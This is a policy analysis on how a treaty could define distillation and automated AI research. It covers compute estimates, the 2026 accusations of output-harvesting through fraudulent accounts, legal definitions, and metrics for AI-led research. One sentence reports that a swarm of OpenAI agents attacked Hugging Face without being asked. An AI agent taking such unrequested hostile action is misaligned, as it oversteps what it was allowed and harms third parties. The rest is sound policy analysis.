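When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, it also released six smaller models trained on R1's answers. They have between 1.5 billion and 70 billion parameters, while R1 has 671 billion. DeepSeek built them by training Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama models on about 800,000 curated examples. *LLM Encoder vs. Decoder* (2025) takes that figure from DeepSeek's description of the 7-billion-parameter model.

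*Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) notes that distillation worked better than applying R1's reinforcement learning directly to a small model. DeepSeek reported that a 32-billion-parameter model solved 72.6% of the problems in the 2024 American mathematics competition after distillation, but 47.0% when trained with reinforcement learning instead.

This takes little compute. If the 800,000 examples average 5,000 tokens, they total 4 billion tokens. By the usual estimates, generating each token takes 2 operations for each of the teacher's 37 billion active parameters, and training a student with 7 billion parameters takes 6 operations per parameter for each training token.

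Generation: 2 × (37 × 10^9) × (4 × 10^9) ≈ 3.0 × 10^20 FLOP

One training pass: 6 × (7 × 10^9) × (4 × 10^9) ≈ 1.7 × 10^20 FLOP

The total is about 4.6 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly 2,000 times below a threshold of 10^24 and 20 times below 10^22. One server with eight H100 chips running at 40% of peak speed could do the training pass in about 15 hours. Even if DeepSeek trained all six students on the full set three times, the total would be about 9.8 × 10^21 FLOP, just under 10^22. Discarded answers would add to the compute used for generation, but a threshold low enough to reliably cover this work would also cover a great many university projects.

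Some projects use far less. For s1, published in early 2025, a team based mainly at Stanford University trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 questions with reasoning written by Google's Gemini. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, or at most about 10^19 FLOP if the chips ran at 40% of peak speed. When made to reason for longer, the trained model solved 57% of the problems in the same competition, up from 27% before the training. In a similar project from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University turned about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 bilingual examples for a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*.

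Most of s1's knowledge came from pretraining rather than from the thousand examples. Alibaba had pretrained its starting model on up to 18 trillion tokens, using roughly 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP. A declaration of large pretraining runs would cover that stage but miss the later training that made the model much better at mathematics in under half an hour.

### The dispute over copying in 2026

In a February 2026 memo to the US House committee on competition with China, OpenAI said that people using accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, and that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs from American models for distillation, The News International reported. In testimony to the same committee, Mahmood (2026) quotes the memo's description of "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines". DeepSeek did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

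Later that month, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude.

| Developer | Exchanges, according to Anthropic | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, scoring answers, rewriting politically sensitive replies |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, use of tools and computers, vision |
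| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, use of tools |

Anthropic attributed the accounts using IP addresses, request data and, in some cases, information from other companies. When it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, it saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. This is fairly specific evidence of organized collection, though it comes from a competitor, and it shows less about how much the student models gained. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026), which supports sanctions, concedes that the public record did not yet show how central distillation was to any particular laboratory.

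In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (September 2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well. They called distillation the core of these companies' strategy and said the Chinese government was likely aware of it.

The agencies list Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in late September 2025, eight months after R1. DeepSeek updated both of its models during 2025, so the agencies may have meant later versions, but Sonnet 4.5 still came out after the stated period ended.

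China's Ministry of Commerce replied the next day that the accusations had no factual or legal basis. It called distillation "a neutral technical method" that companies everywhere use, and said American developers had themselves disclosed extensive distillation of Chinese models, according to The National Law Review's *China's Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of "Industrial-Scale" AI Distillation* (2026). The ministry also threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to the Associated Press, according to its report in Broadband Breakfast, *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026).

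The two governments agree on more than the exchange suggests. The American agencies also call distillation a legitimate and useful technique. An American official told Reuters that Chinese officials, at a meeting in Chengdu in July, said they were open to acting against conduct that amounted to intellectual-property theft. The governments disagree about where ordinary distillation ends. The Straits Times reported in November that Chinese developers had asked their own regulator how to tell the ordinary use of foreign models from the organized collection of outputs for training. A treaty that relied on this distinction would therefore rely on one that the companies concerned can't yet apply.

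### Existing legal definitions

New York's RAISE Act, a law on frontier AI developers that takes effect in January 2027, has the most precise wording. The version the legislature passed defines knowledge distillation as "any supervised learning technique" that uses a larger model or its output to train a smaller one with similar or equivalent capabilities (Hunton, *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*). A distilled model counts as a frontier model if its teacher is one and the distillation costs more than $5 million in computing. *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (Skadden, 2026), written after the governor signed the act, describes the same clause. But the governor had agreed to amendments that brought the act closer to California's SB 53 (Gluck, 2026, *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*), and it is unconfirmed whether the final text keeps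 the clause.

The *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, a U.S. House bill that has not yet become law, defines a "model extraction attack" as the unauthorized extraction of a closed-source model's capabilities to replicate, develop, train or improve another model. The extraction must also get around access controls, use false credentials, or break terms of service that specifically prohibit training on the outputs. A House committee advanced the bill in April, and in mid-November *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging Congress to pass it.

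Another House bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, would give the National Institute of Standards and Technology 180 days to work with companies on a definition of "AI distillation attacks", according to *US bill names N. Korea, Iran among countries of concern* (The Korea Times, 2026). Its sponsors evidently thought no adequate definition existed.

The White House has acted without one. In an April memorandum, its science office accused foreign entities of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns to distill U.S. frontier AI systems". In June, President Trump ordered the military and intelligence agencies to protect frontier models from theft by foreign adversaries (The Next Web, *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*). The government can restrict American exports to an organization by putting it on the Entity List, but by mid-October it had not listed any Chinese developer over distillation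 (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*).

| Definition | What the developer does | Must the student be smaller or weaker? | Does the owner's permission matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act, as passed | Trains a model on a larger model or its output | Smaller, with similar capabilities | No |
| House bill on model theft | Extracts a closed-source model's capabilities to build or improve another | No | Yes |
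| Anthropic's description | Trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one | Less capable | No, though Anthropic separates licit from illicit use |

One case from the security agencies' advisory falls outside all three. The agencies list gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model with about 20 billion parameters, among the models that Moonshot distilled. Moonshot's Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters, so if Kimi K2 was the student, it was larger than its teacher and probably more capable. OpenAI had also published gpt-oss-20b's weights, so the model is not closed-source.

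Comparing the sizes of teacher and student is a bad idea even in ordinary cases. OpenAI has not published the size of o1, so the Shanghai researchers could not know whether their 72-billion-parameter student was smaller than o1. In self-distillation, a network learns from its own earlier predictions, so there is no smaller model. *Self-Knowledge Distillation with Progressive Refinement of Targets* (2020) also notes that students can match or beat teachers of the same size.

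"Similar or equivalent capabilities" is no better, because a developer can't be sure of a student model's abilities before training it. The phrase might also exclude the copying that worries the US government, since the April memorandum concedes that models from unauthorized campaigns "do not replicate the full performance of the original", according to Asia Times.

The $5 million minimum would exclude nearly everything described above. At $2 per chip-hour, $5 million pays for about 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP on H100s running at 40% of peak speed. The 7-billion-parameter student example would cost less than $1,000 at the same speed, or several thousand dollars if generation used the chips inefficiently.

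The House bill avoids these comparisons, but its definition depends on the model owner's permission. The Center for Data Innovation (2026) argues that the bill is too broad because it relies so heavily on terms of service. Companies can change those terms at any time. If OpenAI began allowing competitors to train on its outputs, a project that had counted as an attack would no longer count as one, even with the same teacher, student and data.

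The larger problem for a treaty is that no state would declare that its companies had carried out "attacks" or "unauthorized" extraction. The bill is meant to help officials identify wrongdoers, so it lets them infer a purpose from the volume and timing of questions, but a declarant already knows its own purpose. The treaty needs a neutral description that covers both a company compressing its own model and one copying a rival's. The form can have a field for the teacher model's name without one for whether its owner agreed. Even with neutral wording, a company in China would have an incentive to stay silent about using Claude, because Anthropic doesn't sell access there and naming the model would be an awkward admission.

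### A neutral definition and what it would catch

The simplest definition would cover *training that changes one model's weights using text or probabilities produced by another trained model*. It could fit on one line of a form and be applied before any results are known. It should also remain usable as methods change, because it covers both Hinton's method and the student models trained on R1's outputs without naming either.

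The word "trained" excludes label smoothing, the common technique of making the correct labels slightly less certain. Label smoothing is mathematically the same as learning from a teacher that gives every label an equal probability, but no actual teacher model is involved. "Another" should exclude earlier copies of the student, because otherwise self-distillation and much of ordinary post-training would count as distillation. A model pretrained from scratch would be a different model, even if it had the same name as an earlier one and a higher version number.

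The definition also leaves out scores. Anthropic says DeepSeek used Claude to grade answers for reinforcement learning. The definition of reinforcement learning for reasoning already covers such training if the run is large enough, but smaller runs would escape both definitions. Adding scores to the distillation definition would close this gap, but the definition would then also cover anyone who used an AI model to grade a training exercise.

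Honest laboratories would apply this wording in much the same way. Unfortunately, so would an enormous number of other people:

- A bank uses a complex model's predictions to train a simpler one that its staff can interpret, a practice that *Using Knowledge Distillation to improve interpretable models in a retail banking context* (2022) examines.
- A shop has a chatbot label 50,000 customer emails as complaints or orders, and trains a small program to do the same.
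- A factory trains a compact model on a larger one's answers about machine faults. Eight Chinese government agencies supported distillation for industrial uses in a policy package in January 2026.

None of these matters much to a treaty on frontier AI. The definition is too broad because distillation is one of the least compute-intensive ways to get a useful small model. For the same reason, the important cases fall below any practical compute threshold.

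### Limiting the teacher to frontier models

A treaty could limit declaration to distillation from a frontier model. A bank that trained its own teacher to make predictions about customers would then have nothing to declare. But a shop that used a chatbot to train a program that sorts emails probably would, because many businesses use the best chatbot they can buy. The treaty therefore needs to limit the student as well. Requiring the student to be a general-purpose language model would exclude the shop's program.

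A list of named models would work better than a description of "frontier", which would be hard to apply because a developer often doesn't know how much compute went into someone else's model. There are probably a few dozen models at or near the frontier at any time, and a developer that trains on a model's answers normally knows which model it used. The parties could add new models every few months and remove old ones. R1 would have been on the list in January 2025 but would be out of place in late 2026. The list would also need to cover unreleased models, under code names if necessary, or a laboratory could train student models on its own unreleased model without declaring it.

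With both limits, the treaty would still cover the s1 team, the Shanghai researchers and many start-ups. Setting a minimum amount of teacher output would exempt most of them. If the minimum were 100 million tokens, s1's 1,000 examples would fall far below it and the R1 students' training data far above it. If each exchange in Anthropic's account averaged 1,000 tokens, DeepSeek's campaign would come to 150 million tokens and MiniMax's to 13 billion, so the treaty would cover both. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, a start-up would exceed the minimum after spending only $1,000.

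Setting a minimum would exclude s1, even though s1 greatly improved its model's mathematics. This drawback is acceptable because thousands of groups can repeat a project of that size, and a government reading their declarations would learn little beyond the fact that distillation works.

**Students of students** would also go undeclared. If a company trained its model on answers from R1's 32-billion-parameter student, it would have nothing to declare because the student is not on the list, even though some of what the new model learned came from R1. Just Security cites an analysis that found capabilities spreading from a few Chinese laboratories to others through published techniques and open-weight models. Counting indirect teachers would fix this in principle, but developers would have to trace the ancestry of every model they used, and most open models have some text written by frontier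 models in their training data.

The duty to declare should fall on whoever trains the student. The AI Alliance, a group that promotes open-source AI, objected to the RAISE Act, arguing that developers of open models would have to assess every smaller model distilled from theirs, which it called impossible. A developer that publishes its weights can't know who is using them as a teacher, but whoever trains the student knows which teacher they are using.

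### Web text that AI systems wrote

Since 2022, people have published many chatbot-written pages on the web, and developers collect them in their pretraining data. Read literally, the definition would therefore count almost every pretraining run as distillation. If 1% of a 15-trillion-token collection came from frontier models, it would contain 150 billion such tokens, more than 35 times as many as in the example with the 7-billion-parameter student. The developer also couldn't count these tokens reliably.

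In 2025, DeepSeek said that it had pretrained V3 on ordinary web pages and e-books, that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that it had not deliberately added synthetic data in the final phase of pretraining. The American agencies accuse it of organized collection of model outputs. Both accounts could be true of different stages of training. A definition of distillation that ignored how the text was obtained would treat accidental and deliberate copying alike.

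The treaty should therefore cover outputs only if the developer generated them, or acquired them knowing that they came from a listed model. With the limits on teacher, student and amount, the wording becomes:

*Training that changes the weights of a general-purpose language model on more than 100 million tokens of text or probabilities from another model on the agreed list, if the developer generated this material or acquired it knowing its source.*

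A published collection of ChatGPT conversations would count because it is labeled with its source. A company's own synthetic data for its next model would also count, but a general crawl of the web would not.

Purchased conversations are the hardest case. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) describes purchases of third-party conversations as harder to stop than direct questioning of a model. A broker might collect chats from users of many services and remove the models' names before selling the chats. The buyer could then truthfully say that it didn't know which model had written any given answer. The wording "knowing or having good reason to know" would cover a buyer that paid for a million fluent answers to programming questions and chose not to ask where they came from. It would also reintroduce some disagreement, because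 two honest companies might differ on when a collection looks suspicious enough to ask about its source.

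## Research carried out by AI systems

Pretraining, scaling laws, efficiency, reinforcement learning and distillation describe what a laboratory studies or how it trains a model. In 2026, people at the leading AI companies became more concerned about whether humans or AI systems do the research. An AI system that can write code and run experiments can speed up all five kinds of work at once. Governments that knew how much research such systems were doing might therefore need to know less about each subject.

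The working definition of this category covers research in which AI systems do "much" of the work of designing, coding, running or judging experiments. The vagueness of "much" would be a weakness in a treaty, and several groups tried to find something more precise during the year.

### The letter and Amodei's essays

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed the open letter "Pacing the Frontier" (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, 2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was one of them. The signers wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that the world lacked the tools to control the pace of progress. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted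 in Fortune, 2026). They did not ask for a stop or a pause (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, 2026).

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) went further and gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a programming environment.

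He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators without waiting for its competitors. Amodei stressed that pacing does not mean halting training.

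He called AI's part in building the next generation of AI "recursive self-improvement" and wrote that it was starting to happen across the industry. In November, he said that AI models could not yet build their successors without human intervention, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself* (2026). The two statements are consistent because the November one was about "full" recursive self-improvement. But if a treaty used the term without "full", each laboratory could decide for itself whether it meant AI contributing to its successors, which had already begun, or AI building them without human intervention.

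The November essay also commits Anthropic to waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at developing later models, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls for legislation to include such speed limits and suggests 60 to 90 days. During the wait, Anthropic may still use the new model for safety and security research once it has confirmed that the model is safe to use internally, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

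This performer-based rule applies to the model doing the research rather than to the company. Anthropic can interpret "research aimed at developing later models" however it likes because it has no treaty partner who might read the phrase differently.

### Two proposals from outside the companies

The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, examined the letter in August 2026 and found the term "pacing" vague. It proposed that policymakers specify which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. A company that exceeded a threshold would have incentives to move staff and computing power to safety work or new applications. IFP also wants the United States to use its dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on rapid gains in AI capability.

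IFP leaves the choice of activities open. Its suggestions include work above a certain speed and work on particular kinds of capability. Choosing by capability would bring back the problems of effect-based definitions, since a laboratory would have to say which capabilities its research might improve.

There is already good evidence that speed is no easier to measure. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports METR's estimate that the company's benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if it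 includes other companies' models. If the threshold were 1.5 times the earlier pace, Anthropic could be above or below it depending on how the estimate was calculated. METR also attributed only about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, and called that figure tentative.

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, published several options the same month. Under one of them, companies could conduct or assist AI research only with models that had finished training at least nine months earlier. The group's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) acknowledges that auditors would have to look at what a model was doing and decide whether it counted as AI research. The group thinks this "seems doable with some iteration". It would like to exempt testing, monitoring and safety research, but would drop the exemptions if they made the rule too complicated or too easy to evade.

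It makes a similar point about a limit on each company's total risk, which would require auditors to classify "in what interactions AIs are being used to automate AI R&D". An interaction is much smaller than a research project. A researcher may have hundreds of exchanges with a model in a day, some about an experiment and others about travel expenses. Classifying each exchange avoids having to decide where a project begins and ends, but nobody could do it by hand. A company would probably use an AI model as the classifier, and two companies with different classifiers would report different totals for identical work.

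Another of the group's options would require companies to devote a minimum share of their computing, perhaps 70%, to answering requests from outside customers. This mostly avoids the problem, because an auditor would only have to recognize a customer. A declaration could similarly require a company to report the share of its computing that did not serve customers. That figure would be clear, but it would be a poor measure of automation because it would include research done by people as well as by AI. A company could also lower it by paying another firm to generate training data and counting that firm as a customer. The AI Futures Project would ban purchases of AI-generated data for this reason.

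### How companies measure themselves

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish measures of how much research their models do, but they measure different things.

**Anthropic's R&D Automation Index** grades pieces of work by how far Claude leads them. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company said Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Work counts as led by Claude if it reaches level AL4, at which people still supervise. Anthropic used its own models to assign the grades.

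**OpenAI's "automated research intern"** is a milestone rather than a scale. *Research acceleration*, which OpenAI published the same month, describes a system that can do well-defined research tasks a skilled researcher would need a few days to finish. It works under human direction, and people set the research priorities. OpenAI said that, by its own measurements, it had reached the milestone. But people had to intervene in over half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

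The key terms are "leads" in one standard and "well-defined" in the other. If a person writes a two-page plan and Claude spends three days carrying it out, the task fits OpenAI's description of an intern's work fairly well, but whether Claude led it depends on how much weight the grader gives to the plan. A laboratory could therefore report a high level of automation by one company's standard and a low level by the other's without misleading anybody.

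Three very different figures describe AI's contribution to research at Anthropic over roughly the same few months. In informal polls and interviews that METR reviewed, employees who used the company's most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. METR estimated that the resulting progress was about twice as fast as before, and the index stood at 26%. An official filling in a form that asked "How automated is your AI research?" could defend any of these figures.

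An outside assessor and a company can also draw different conclusions from the company's own data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models in mid-July were low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR also said the public version of Anthropic's report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* (2026). American and Chinese officials would have more room to disagree than METR and Anthropic, which are on good terms and share a language.

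Much of the evidence is also secret. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep it from other developers. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said that explaining exactly what caused the speedup could give others "a road map". A company that withholds this evidence from the public is unlikely to give it to a foreign government.

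### Four hard examples

A researcher with a coding assistant decides to test a new way of mixing training data. The assistant writes nearly all the code and fixes the errors, and she reads the results and chooses the next test. This is automated research under the definition at the start of this section, because AI did much of the coding. It would also count as "assisting" under the AI Futures Project's nine-month rule, but would probably not count as led by Claude on Anthropic's index.

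IFP divides the abilities needed for automation into software engineering and "research taste", the ability to decide which experiments are worth trying. A treaty could limit declarations to research in which AI makes that decision, so researchers who choose their own experiments would have nothing to declare. But METR found that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from people using models as research assistants, so this definition would leave out much of what was speeding up research in 2026.

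A researcher gives 20 AI agents a list of training settings to search overnight. By morning, the agents have started 200 small runs, abandoned the bad ones early and found a good combination of settings, without a person directing any of the 200 choices.

Ordinary programs have chosen experiments without human approval for years. The search program CARBS, for example, chose each of the 340 runs it used to tune a language model's settings. If the treaty covers language-model agents but not CARBS, a laboratory has to declare a search only because a language model chose the runs. If it covers both, students who use free search software count as doing automated AI research. The better rule is to cover only general-purpose models. This treats two nearly identical searches differently, but an agent that can run a search can usually also rewrite the experiment, which CARBS can't do.

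**Agents doing safety research.** IFP describes a project in which Anthropic's models proposed and tested their own hypotheses on an open problem in AI safety. The models achieved a 97% improvement, compared with 23% for two human researchers who had a similar amount of time. This is clearly automated AI research, but most governments would want to encourage research on AI safety.

Anthropic's waiting period exempts safety research, which makes sense for a rule that delays research, but the exemption would be hard to apply in a treaty. The AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety and capabilities, and thinks a regulator would find the two very difficult to separate. For example, a method for catching a model's mistakes can also provide scores for training a better one. A declaration doesn't delay research, so it can cover safety research and include a line for stating the work's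 purpose. Including safety research would also make the declared figures more useful, since agents that can do a week of it could probably do a week of research on training methods.

A definition of AI research based only on the employer would include all the ordinary software work that agents do at an AI company. According to Mynavi News, Amodei said in November that Anthropic was replacing outside software with its own wherever possible, and that Claude had made this faster. If agents built a new customer invoicing system, that work would count under the definition even though it isn't AI research.

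A program that schedules training runs on the company's chips is harder to classify, because it contains no experiment but every experiment depends on it. Two honest companies could easily classify it differently. A treaty could settle most such cases by following the company's internal budget, so that an agent's work counts as research if a research team pays for it. Companies would then have to keep such budgets, and keep them in roughly the same way.

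### Three things a laboratory could count

Since "automated" is hard to define, a treaty could use a quantity a laboratory can measure. The three most plausible are the compute AI systems use while doing research, the share of research tasks they do without human direction, and the number of agents running.

**Compute** can use the rule for generated text, about 2 operations per active parameter for each token that a model reads or writes. Suppose the 20 agents in the overnight search use a model with 100 billion active parameters and handle 10 million tokens each:

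2 × (100 × 10^9) × (20 × 10^7) = 4 × 10^19 FLOP

If each of the 200 training runs takes 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP, the runs total 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP, or 600 times as much compute as the agents use. The treaty would have to specify which figure to declare. Counting only the agents' compute is better, because the training runs may already be declarable and a laboratory would have done some of them anyway.

Compute does not measure the quality of the work or the extent of human involvement. If a new model does the same research with a tenth of the compute, the declared figure falls by 90%. A thousand researchers asking their assistants for small pieces of code could use as much compute as a fully automated laboratory.

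**The share of tasks** done without human direction comes closest to what the letter's signers were worried about, but it depends on what counts as a task. Suppose a researcher asks agents to find out why a training run keeps failing, and the agents choose and run 40 checks. If the whole investigation is one task, a person directed it and the share is zero. If the request and each check count separately, the agents did 40 of 41 tasks without direction, or 98%.

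"Direction" is no easier to define. A company could have an employee approve every step with a click and report that people directed everything. The share of work led by AI also can't be known in advance, because people step in when agents get stuck. Nor does that share reflect the amount of research. A laboratory where AI leads 260 of 1,000 tasks would report 26%, and one where it leads 1,000 of 10,000 would report 10%, although the second has almost four times as much AI-led work.

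**The number of agents** is the simplest figure to ask for and probably the least useful. A laboratory that runs 1,000 agents for ten minutes would report a hundred times as many agents as one that runs ten agents for 30 days, but it would use only 167 agent-hours, compared with 7,200. Counting agent-hours would account for running time, but not for differences in speed or ability between models. Agents can also start other agents to help them, and companies may disagree about whether to count the helpers.

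| Test | Compute used by AI systems | Share of tasks without direction | Number of agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can be listed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Honest declarants apply it alike | Mostly, with rules on which work counts | No | Only with a definition of an agent |
| Works before results are known | Yes, from a planned budget | No | Roughly |
| Catches the right work | Includes minor assistance and misses gains in quality | Best aimed, but misses the amount of work | Misses how long and how well the agents work |
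| Lasts as methods change | Yes, if the parties update the threshold | Until the share approaches 100% | Poorly, once agents routinely start others |

Compute is the best of the three for deciding who has to declare. A treaty could require a declaration from:

*Any organization whose general-purpose AI models use more than 10^23 FLOP in a year, in reading and writing tokens, to design, code, run or judge experiments on general-purpose AI models.*

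The threshold is a rough judgment. Suppose a university group has 20 researchers, each with a coding assistant that handles 5 million tokens a day. With the same 100-billion-parameter model, they would use about 5 × 10^21 FLOP in 250 working days, a twentieth of the threshold. A company with 2,000 researchers whose agents handle 100 million tokens per person each day would use 10^25 FLOP, or 100 times the threshold. These token counts are guesses and could be out of date within a year. But even if they were wrong by a factor of ten, the university would use at most half the threshold and the company at least ten times it.

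The university couldn't do this calculation exactly, because the developers of commercial models rarely publish the number of active parameters, but its bill does list tokens. For organizations that rent their models, the treaty could therefore set the threshold at 500 billion tokens a year, equivalent to 10^23 FLOP for a model of this size.

### When AI does most of the research

The main objection to this category is that it will soon cover nearly all AI research. IFP cites a simple METR forecast in which AI systems do over 99% of AI research tasks by 2032, and statements from the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic that put full automation at 2028. Even if these dates are several years too early, nearly every frontier company would exceed the threshold from the start, so a government would learn very little from a list of companies that use AI for research.

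A declaration can answer this by reporting degree instead of presence. Once an organization is over the threshold, its form could ask for:

- the total compute its AI systems used for research, and what share this was of all its computing
- the share of that research compute used more than four hours after a person last gave an instruction
- the date on which the newest model doing the research finished training

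The four-hour line is a cruder version of "without human direction", but a laboratory could calculate it from its records without defining a task. It is easy to distort, because an employee could bring the figure to zero by typing "continue" every three hours. The training date draws on Anthropic's waiting period and the nine-month proposal, and would show whether a company was immediately using new models to develop their successors. The parties would have to decide whether a small update to an existing model counts as a new one.

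These figures describe how a laboratory works but don't measure how fast it is progressing. IFP notes that Anthropic's tests showed its recent models on a faster trend, while Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent speedup as of August 2026. Either result could be compatible with heavy automation. A laboratory might hand most of its research to agents and still advance no faster, for example because it had run short of good training data or chips for experiments.

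The reply also depends on companies using the same method in every report. Two laboratories that classify scheduling software differently will never have exactly comparable totals, but a government could still notice if one laboratory's total rose tenfold. Yearly reports would be too slow for this. By Anthropic's own measure, the share of research led by Claude rose from under 1% to 26% in six months. A declaration filed in February would have shown almost no research led by Claude, and the next one would have been due a year later.

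## A combined definition tried on ten projects

Article 18(a) of the Additional Protocol is a short list of processes with a few exclusions. A definition of AI research could follow the same pattern, but it would also need a minimum amount of compute, because students use most of the same methods as frontier laboratories.

The clause below is only an illustration. No government or organization has proposed it, and its numbers are rough judgments.

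> **Illustrative clause**
>
> *General-purpose AI research* means any project that applies one or more of these methods to a general-purpose model:
>
> (a) training a new or existing model to predict text, code or other data;
>
> (b) training a model on scores that software assigns to its own attempts at tasks;
>
> (c) training a model on text or probabilities from another model on the agreed list, if the developer generated this material or acquired it knowing its source;
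>
> (d) training one model at two or more sites whose connections are too slow for ordinary training.
>
> A project counts if its training runs could together take more than 10^22 operations or, under (c), if it uses more than 100 million tokens from listed models.
>
> A model is general-purpose if human language or computer code makes up more than 1% of its past and planned training data.
>
> The term does not include the control of robots or vehicles, the testing of finished models, or the analysis of published results.

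### What each part adds and what it misses

An official could list the four methods on a form with yes and no boxes for each. Scaling-law studies don't need their own entry, because they are series of ordinary training runs and the rule on total compute covers them. Automated AI research isn't listed either, because it concerns who does the work. The form could instead ask how much compute AI systems used in each project.

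The list misses most research on algorithmic efficiency, because a new optimizer or network design counts only when someone tries it in a large enough project. It also misses data work that involves no training. Scher and colleagues include data curation and data generation in their definition of "methods used to create frontier models", though Article VIII of their draft doesn't use the term. Under the illustrative clause, a company could spend a year improving its text collection and have nothing to declare until it trained a model on the result.

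The compute minimum applies to whole projects, so it covers StepFun's 302 scaling-law runs, which took 5.0 × 10^22 FLOP in total. It also covers the reinforcement learning for R1-Zero. A minimum of 10^23 FLOP would probably have missed both. But two-thirds of the 36 methods that Barnett studied took no more than 10^22 FLOP to develop. Distillation has a separate minimum because DeepSeek may have trained all six of its R1 student models with slightly less than 10^22 FLOP.

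The main drawback of such a low limit is that some universities would exceed it. At $2 per chip-hour, 10^22 operations cost about $14,000 on H100s running at 40% of peak speed. Scher and colleagues, who propose requiring approval for training above the same limit, argue that hobbyists would not exceed it by accident. They estimate that 16 H100s, which cost around $500,000 in 2025, would need about a week to reach it.

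Limiting the definition to general-purpose models exempts weather forecasting and most protein research, but the limit is crude. A program trained only on sentences paired with their translations would count as general-purpose, even though it can only translate.

Unlike the exemption for applications in MIRI's Article VIII, the exclusions in the illustrative clause don't depend on whether the work advances general capabilities, so a laboratory doesn't have to predict what its research will lead to. But the exclusions give companies a reason to describe a project as robot control.

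### The ten projects

| Project | Training compute (FLOP) | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| A frontier company pretrains a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens | 6.3 × 10^24 | Declared | Method (a), 630 times the minimum |
| A university group fits a scaling law to 50 small models | 5.4 × 10^20 | Not declared | Below the minimum |
| A student tests a new optimizer on one chip | 2 × 10^20 | Not declared | Below the minimum |
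| An engineer at a large company tests faster attention code on 10,000 H100s for an hour | 1.4 × 10^22 | Disputed | The test trains a model, but only to measure speed |
| A start-up trains an open model with 4 billion parameters to reason | 2.6 × 10^20 | Not declared | Below the minimum |
| A robot maker trains an open language model to plan tasks and move a mechanical arm | 3 × 10^22 | Disputed | Planning may go beyond "control" |
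| A phone maker compresses its own language model from 30 billion parameters to 3 billion | 1.8 × 10^22 | Declared | Method (a) |
| A company trains a large protein model on amino acid sequences alone | 10^24 | Not declared | No human language or code |
| A safety team retrains a frontier model to see how dangerous it could become | 1.6 × 10^22 | Disputed | The work is both testing and training |
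| AI agents try 40 ideas overnight, with five training runs for each | 2.4 × 10^22 | Disputed | This could be one project or 40 |

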